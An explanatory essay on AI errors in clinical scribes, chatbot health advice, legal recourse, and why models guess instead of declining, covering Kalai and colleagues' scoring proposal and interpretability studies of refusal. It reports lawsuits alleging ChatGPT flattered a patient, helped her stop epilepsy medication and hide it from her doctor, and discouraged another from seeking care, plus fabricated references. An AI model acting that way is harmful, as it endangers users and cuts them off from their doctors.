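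AI scribes still made many mistakes in 2025. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who were using one that August. About a third saw errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. Only 57% said they often or almost always corrected errors. Errors were more likely when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history, or when the patient's first language wasn't English. Yet 80% said the scribe saved them time on paperwork, and 55% thought its notes were better than standard ones.

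A Canadian figure sounds far worse, but it counts products rather than notes. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes how Ontario officials tested 20 government-approved scribes in two simulated consultations. All 20 had some problem. More than half recorded wrong medical information, such as the wrong drug, and 45% invented something, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). That 45% is 9 of the 20 products, and it includes any scribe that made up even one detail in one note.

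One critic, the consultant Will Falk, objected that the tests were several years old, Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported. His objection seems exaggerated, since the C.D. Howe Institute describes the findings as applying to tools in use through summer 2025. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, also found that doctors didn't have to confirm that they had checked a note, and recommended that the software require them to. The minister responsible replied that doctors still make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). But when her own doctor used a scribe, Spence asked for someone to look over the transcript.

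A doctor's review catches inventions, though the direct evidence is thin. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each used the draft with the invention to write a discharge note. Five deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in.

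Experience helps in other medical work too, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while the inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, but they do show that trained people can follow a bad suggestion even with the evidence in front of them.

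Doctors writing without AI also put false information in patient records. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoning patients written by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and physicians. The physicians averaged 0.28 fabrications per record, against 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and 0.26 for DeepSeek. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models did worse overall because they left out more than twice as much as the physicians did.

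A Dutch hospital got a similar result in April 2025, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which were written by AI. They found the AI versions about as correct as the doctors' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. In clinical notes, omission may now be a bigger weakness than invention, and it is probably harder to catch because nothing in the text shows the reader what is missing.

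### Health questions without a clinician

People ask chatbots health questions they might have asked a doctor. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. An error in a chatbot's answer can be as dangerous as one in a clinical note, but no clinician has to sign the answer.

The best-known test is an audit in the journal *BMJ Open*, described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field graded the answers. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers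 to medical questions half the time*.

The researchers counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. This measures bad advice, so an answer can be problematic without containing any invented facts, for example if it gives a quack remedy as much space as a proven one. The researchers judged references separately and found fabrications, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

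The researchers had also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. One question, quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes the benefits exist. People do ask such questions, but they aren't typical, so the audit's "half" doesn't measure the share of all health answers that are bad. Open-ended questions drew 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

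BMJ Group's summary appears to be wrong in listing 29 of Grok's 50 answers as highly problematic. That would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that quality didn't differ significantly between the five. The 29 probably includes Grok's somewhat problematic answers.

Other tests count unsafe answers separately from problematic ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study of older chatbots in which 22% of Claude's answers and 43% of Llama's were problematic. Unsafe answers were less common, at 5% for Claude and 13% for both Llama and GPT-4o. The rosacea researchers checked references and found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's were fabricated. A wrong dose is much more likely to hurt a patient than a fabricated reference is.

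Newer models do better on at least some subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots by asking each 11 questions about a wrist injury. ChatGPT 5.5 and the search-based Perplexity made no clinical errors. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made errors in 4 of their 11 answers, but the researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. Wrist injuries are a fairly safe subject, so these results are weak evidence of how chatbots handle questions about seizures or chest pain.

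Human experts aren't always more accurate than chatbots. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, evaluators marked 17% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5% of answers from now long-outdated chatbots. They rated about 10% of the experts' answers and about 3% of the chatbots' as potentially harmful or misleading. Missing key information counted as an error, which probably raised the error rate for experts who wrote briefly.

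Two lawsuits from 2026 allege much more serious harm than a poor answer. In July Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

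In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death. Wan had epilepsy, and her medication affected her speech. She had lost her job and feared she would do badly in interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctor but eventually drew up a schedule for coming off the drug and advised her not to mention it at an appointment. They allege that it praised her "very robust avoidance strategy" after she declined a blood test, and that when she later described worrying symptoms, it reassured her they were only withdrawal. She died around 12 February, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

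*A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (Cara, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Wan's case heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew on 13 February, about a day after Wan died. *New York Times* reporters have seen her transcripts, so it may be easier to establish what ChatGPT wrote than whether it caused her death.

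Neither suit is mainly about invented facts. The false reassurance that Wan's parents describe comes closest, because it included a specific claim about what her symptoms meant. But a chatbot could draw up a dangerous schedule, or encourage a patient to hide it, without getting any date or reference wrong. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 for being too agreeable and flattering. Agreeing with a frightened user is a different fault from guessing a birthday, and training a model to say "I don't know" wouldn't necessarily stop it from being too agreeable.

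Consumers do not always lack a safeguard. In the Wan case, the patient had a doctor and an appointment, and a blood test would have revealed the falling level of the drug. If the allegations are true, the chatbot helped her avoid the people who could have caught the error.

### What a total hides

To compare small losses with large ones, suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million casual questions and it gets 5% of them, or 500,000, wrong. If people act on 10% of those wrong answers, and each time a different person loses $2, the total loss is $100,000, spread over 50,000 people.

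Now set that beside one faulty report and one patient injury, with equally made-up costs:

| | Who loses | Loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million casual questions | 50,000 users | $2 | $100,000 |
| One faulty report | 1 client | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One injury from a wrong clinical note | 1 patient | $100,000 in care and lost pay | $100,000 |

Hardly anyone would call the three cases equally bad, even though the total loss is the same in each. The 50,000 users have each lost less than the price of a coffee. A government department can absorb a $100,000 loss and recover some of it. The patient may be in pain for years, and that pain is not included in the $100,000.

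The average loss is no better as a measure. If one of the 50,000 users had asked about a drug and suffered the same injury as the patient, the average would rise from $2 to about $4. That still sounds trivial, and nobody in the group lost that amount.

The example is also unfair to critics of chatbots, because it compares a single report with a small fraction of chatbot use. At more than 600 million requests for information a day, ChatGPT would receive 10 million questions in about 24 minutes, and at the made-up rates the losses would exceed $6 million a day. But these losses depend heavily on those rates. If the chatbot got 1% of answers wrong and people acted on 1% of the wrong answers, the loss from 10 million questions would be $2,000 instead of $100,000.

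Errors in consumer chatbots usually do less harm than errors in business reports or clinical care, and paying someone to check every casual answer would cost far more than the errors do. Concern about the lack of such checks is justified for the small share of questions where acting on a wrong answer can harm someone's health or lose them a legal right or a lot of money. For these questions, an ordinary user faces much the same danger as a patient or a client, with less protection.

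### Who can get anything back

The Australian department recovered money without going to court, though less than a quarter of the fee. Its contract tied the last payment to a report that met professional standards, so it could point to the errors and ask for the instalment back without proving that anyone had been harmed.

A patient can't reclaim an instalment, as the client for a faulty business report might, but can hold the clinician responsible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states that "The clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed." The AI scribe it describes turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and once added advice to continue chemotherapy to a heart patient's draft note. If a doctor signs such a note and it injures someone, the patient can complain to a professional regulator or sue for negligence, and the record will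 help to show what went wrong. Negligence cases are slow and hard to win, but the doctor's duty is clear, as it is for lawyers whom courts fine for citing invented cases.

Consumers have much less legal recourse than business clients or patients. OpenAI's terms cap most claims by free users at $100, where the law allows, and Mark Walters lost his defamation case against the company partly because ChatGPT warns users that it can be wrong. Air Canada had to honour its own chatbot's false promise to a customer who had bought a ticket, but people who use a general assistant have made no similar purchase from its maker.

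In the European Union, this is due to change for some injuries under a new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to hand over evidence. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume either once the claimant shows that it is likely.

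The Directive also weakens the disclaimers. A company can't use its terms to exclude this liability, and according to the Directive's preamble, a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a defective AI scribe and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the scribe's maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor.

But the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

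| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to a reputation or invasion of privacy |
| Damage to private property | Damage to property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Claims by companies and public bodies |

A family in the position of Wan's parents could bring a claim in Europe if the product was new enough. Ross could not recover the $457 he lost over his Honduran visa, nor could someone who lost $2 recover that. Holmen could not claim for a false murder story, and a client could not claim for a faulty consulting report.

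Even an injured user's claim might fail, because under the preamble, information also isn't a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of a reader who suffered a toxic skin reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot maker could argue that its answers are information too. The user could reply that software wrote the answer, and that software is defective if it produces dangerous instructions. The Directive doesn't settle this.

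Europeans have to rely on national law for losses the Directive doesn't cover. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

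## Whether a chatbot could decline instead of guessing

Some models already decline to answer when they lack the facts, while others almost never do. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers made up 200 names in the two-word Latin style of real microbes and asked 57 language models to classify each one, with "NA" allowed for an unknown species. The models classified the nonexistent microbe in 34% of their answers. OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano did this for 0.5% of the names, and Meta's llama-3.2-3b-instruct did it for 92%.

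The test shows that models differ greatly in how readily they guess. It doesn't show how gpt-5-nano would treat a real microbe, because a model that answered "NA" every time would have had a perfect score. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar difference when models were asked about obscure people. Some often answered "unknown", while others wrote a confident biography every time. An answer of "unknown" would have been better for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer.

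Kalai and colleagues think models guess because of how developers train and test them. *Nature* published a version of their paper in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Why training leaves errors behind

Kalai and colleagues start with telling valid statements from invalid ones, which is an easier task than writing. In a set of statements about birthdays, for example, half might be true statements from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can be used to sort them, because it gives every statement a probability, and sorting only requires labeling those above a certain cutoff as valid.

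A model that wrote only true statements would have to give them high probabilities and errors low ones, so it would also be good at sorting true statements from errors. A model that sorts them badly will therefore also write errors. Specifically, its error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, minus two corrections.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so it misclassifies about half the statements as valid or invalid. Doubling that rate gives about 100%, so nearly every such birthday the model writes will be wrong. The first correction, which depends on how many valid answers there are for each invalid one, is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

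The second correction depends on how well the model is calibrated. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give real text as high a probability as possible. If the model consistently gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve its fit to the text, so training tends to remove the mismatch. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage.

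This implies, oddly, that a model fresh from the first stage of training makes errors because it imitates its training text well. Errors are easy to avoid without the need to imitate text. A program that used a list of stored answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never invent a fact. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

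They also estimate how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. There is then about a 20% chance that her next bird will be a species she hasn't recorded. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

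The full formula subtracts a little for chance and for the small number of possible answers. With a billion training examples and good calibration, this lowers the 20% to about 19%. The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no mistakes. Real text is messier, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse. Their result fits the finding by Linardon and colleagues that GPT-4o invented far more references on body dysmorphic disorder than on depression.

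Other errors come from a poor method rather than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the company's reasoning model, R1, got the number right by spelling out the word letter by letter.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The second stage of training leaves many of these errors in place. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than declining. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know.

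Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. The tester picks a confidence level, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

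p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is greater than t, meaning the model's confidence is above the level the tester chose.

| Confidence level t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
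| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

The rule would reverse the ranking of the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher when only right answers count. With t at 0.5, however, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The older model would stay ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.04 of a point.

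Even gpt-5-thinking-mini's score of −4 is worse than the zero it would have scored by declining every question. It answered 48 questions in 100, getting 22 right and 26 wrong, so it guessed too often for a test that deducts one point per wrong answer. It might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the penalty.

The confidence level, t, could also depend on the stakes. In a friendly quiz, a wrong answer may do about as much harm as a right one does good, which makes t 0.5. Daniel Ross lost $457 when he relied on Google's AI for visa advice. Suppose a right answer would have saved him $5 worth of time compared with opening the government's page. The sensible level is then the loss divided by the loss plus the gain, or 457/462, which is about 99%. For a drug dose the level should be higher still, and a chatbot that can't reach it should send the user to a pharmacist.

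Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty for an error to the real harm, which depends on the question, the product and the user. They think it matters more to state the penalty in the test, even if the number is arbitrary. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one will each do better on some tests, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. If it is stated, a single model could do best at every penalty level by answering more often when the penalty is small and declining more often when it is large.

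Kalai and colleagues call tests that state their marking scheme "open-rubric" evaluations. A tester can ask the same questions with several different penalties for wrong answers and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises, and whether its answers are right at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. They call this "behavioral calibration". The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

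Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Among AI tests, AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right (t = 0.5). But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few careful tests make little difference when hundreds of others reward guessing. They want penalties in the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which measures how well models repair software.

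Kalai and colleagues make a persuasive case about incentives but offer little evidence. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, told an audience that the work is "entirely theoretical", and the 2025 preprint includes no experiment in which a developer changed the marking and got a more careful model. The marking also can't be the whole explanation, because the 57 models in the microbe test came from an industry that uses much the same benchmarks, and their rates of invention still ranged from 0.5% to 92%. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train a model to decline.

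### What happens inside a model

To decline instead of guessing, a chatbot needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. Researchers have found such signals and have begun to work out why they don't stop models from guessing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the clearest account. The company's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some patterns strengthen or weaken others. They then switched patterns on or off to see whether the model's answer changed.

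Researchers found that Claude declines to answer by default. One group of patterns in the model, active whenever a user asks a question, pushes it towards saying that it doesn't have enough information. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a second group that responds to familiar names suppresses the refusal, and Claude answers. The name "Michael Batkin" is unfamiliar, so the refusal stays in place. When the researchers artificially switched on this second group for a question about Batkin, Claude fairly consistently said that he plays chess.

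The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The name had weakly activated the patterns for familiar people. When the researchers suppressed those patterns strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It had also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

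This could explain why a chatbot invents a book by a real scholar, as ChatGPT did with Harold Coward. It would also fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that fake references tend to name unusually prominent authors, though that could also happen because famous names are more likely words for a model to produce. Under either explanation, a familiar name in an answer is no reason to trust the rest of it.

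Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions, and that some of the patterns may be products of the tools. At the time, people needed hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers also had to change the patterns far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, so the account is probably incomplete even for this one model.

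In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in ten open models from five developers. Before a model writes anything, it scores every token that could come first. The researchers compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the higher-scoring of the two matched whether the model went on to answer or decline.

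The questions came from three collections that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Given one question of each kind, the models favoured answering over declining more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

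To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each of the model's components. Software then adjusted all the dials together to find the ones that affected the choice between answering and declining. Typically only about 5% of the components mattered. Those that push towards answering tend to act early in the calculation, while those that push towards declining tend to act later and are often too weak by then to reverse the result.

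Turning up the late components made the models more careful but less useful. They answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%).

A small program that read the components' activity and decided for the models whether to answer or decline was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models on their own. It also cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the other figures imply, unwarranted answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%, so most of the gain came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined.

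These models are much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, though the program also improved on the choices of two somewhat larger models. More importantly, Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that can't be answered from the available information. The question of Kalai's birthday is different because it has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

### Signals in a made-up reference

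A reference combines several facts, and a model may have learned some of them and not others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models generate roughly 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory. They checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI against a scholarly database, and used web search for doubtful cases.

The models got author names wrong more often than any other detail. When the researchers asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the author names right in more than 14% of them, and the best model got every detail right in 8%. Asking for five at a time raised that model's share of fully correct references to 10.5%. The first two references in a list were also the most accurate, which is another reason to ask for a short list.

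The researchers then studied the internal activity of that best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether a given detail was false. Classifiers trained on titles or authors worked well on the same kind of detail. But a classifier trained on one kind did little better than chance on the others, so at least in this model, no single internal signal covers every detail of a reference.

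The researchers then searched about 1.8 million neurons, the model's smallest working parts, for those whose activity reliably correlated with false details. They found between 30 and 224 for each kind of detail. Quadrupling the activity of the neurons linked to false titles cut the share of correct titles from 76% to 5%, while switching them off raised it to 83%. Switching off the neurons linked to false author lists raised the share of correct lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made every kind of detail less accurate.

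The repair worked for only some details. Switching off the neurons for years and venues made those details slightly to moderately less accurate, and the gain for DOIs was less than one percentage point. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references, from one model and one academic field. Even after the repair, more than three-quarters of the author lists were wrong, so the model still needed to decline.

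The separate signals that Chen and colleagues found suggest that a chatbot could decline part of a request, which would be more useful than rejecting all of it. If it has high confidence in a paper's title but not in the authors, it could give the title and leave the authors blank. Someone with a real title can quickly find the rest, while invented authors may send them searching in the wrong place. Similarly, "sometime in autumn" would have been a better answer for Kalai's birthday than 3 July, if the model had that information.

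### What declining costs

Any model that declines more often will sometimes withhold a correct answer. How much this matters depends on how well the model distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that a chatbot can decline to guess and lose very few right answers. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer right ones, or about 25 wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost. They are different models, so the lost answers may have nothing to do with caution. Turning up the late components in Nguyen and colleagues' models worked much less well, causing roughly one needless refusal for each unwarranted answer avoided.

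Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, giving up one right answer to avoid one wrong answer is worthwhile only if the wrong answer does more harm than the right one does good. That is usually the case for questions about visa rules but rarely for film trivia. Giving up one right answer to avoid 25 wrong ones is worthwhile on almost any subject.

A very large model doesn't necessarily make this judgment better than a small one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, while one that has learned a little has to determine whether that is enough. In the microbe test, gpt-5-nano invented answers less often than the larger GPT-5, but only by two percentage points. More knowledge gives a model fewer occasions to guess, but Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that it doesn't by itself make the model guess less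 often on the questions it still can't answer.

Users also want different levels of caution from the same chatbot, since a guess is welcome in a quiz but not when checking a medicine. A user could borrow a rule that Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests and ask the chatbot to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow such an instruction accurately. Seifi and Seyfi's results are discouraging, since they told chatbots not to fabricate references and the chatbots still did.

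### Whether users would accept it

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in 2025, in response to Kalai and colleagues, that people may prefer a chatbot that always answers. If so, better benchmark scoring won't be enough, because a developer whose model declines when unsure could top every reformed leaderboard and still lose its customers to a developer whose model guesses.

Users may see a chatbot that admits doubt as worse, even when it is more reliable. Experiments on trust give this some support, since signs of low confidence made people trust an answer less.

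But the objection probably exaggerates how often a careful chatbot would decline. Gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions, but developers choose such questions because they are hard. Most requests for facts are easier, and many other requests are for advice or writing, where the answer may not depend on a single fact. A chatbot can also search the web before declining. If it still declines, it can tell the user that the search found no reliable answer, which helps them decide whether to look elsewhere.

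ChatGPT's audience kept growing after OpenAI introduced models that decline more often, which is weak evidence against the objection. Most users may never have noticed the change, and they might have used ChatGPT more if it had guessed, but a moderate increase in caution didn't drive the public away.

No public experiment seems to have settled the question. A chatbot maker could do so fairly easily by giving some users a more cautious version and measuring whether they come back, whether they check fewer answers, and whether they lose less money. Makers have the users and data for such a test, which outside researchers lack.

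### Errors that would remain

A model that declined to answer every time it was unsure would still make errors, because it can be confident and wrong. This may have happened with Ross's outdated visa rule and the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac.

A threshold also allows some errors by design. If a perfectly calibrated model answers whenever it is more than 90% sure, up to one in ten of its answers can be wrong. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes ten separate claims, each independently 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Kalai and colleagues count an answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood, but they accept that counting the falsehoods would be more natural. For a biography or a travel plan, the useful skill is leaving out the doubtful claims and keeping the rest.

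Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing reliable, training that marks answers only as right or wrong still favors an invented answer over an honest report of failure. When a question is unclear, the chatbot can ask what the user means. If someone asks about "phones" and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones may be useless to them.

### What the developers tell their models to do

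OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models' behaviour that favour admitting doubt. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's Model Spec states that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid sounding more or less sure than it is.

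The two rules differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's ranks a confident error below an admission of doubt. Anthropic's is a standard of honesty that counts against both false confidence and hedging about something the chatbot knows. Neither rule specifies how sure a model must be before it answers, a number that Kalai and colleagues want testers to state.

Written rules have had limited effect where training encourages guessing. OpenAI cited its rule in the same post where it reported that o4-mini almost never declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 came out months after the constitution, but on AA-Omniscience it still guessed far more often than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon when it didn't know the answer. A current model from a major developer can therefore guess much less often, though Carbon also gave fewer right answers.
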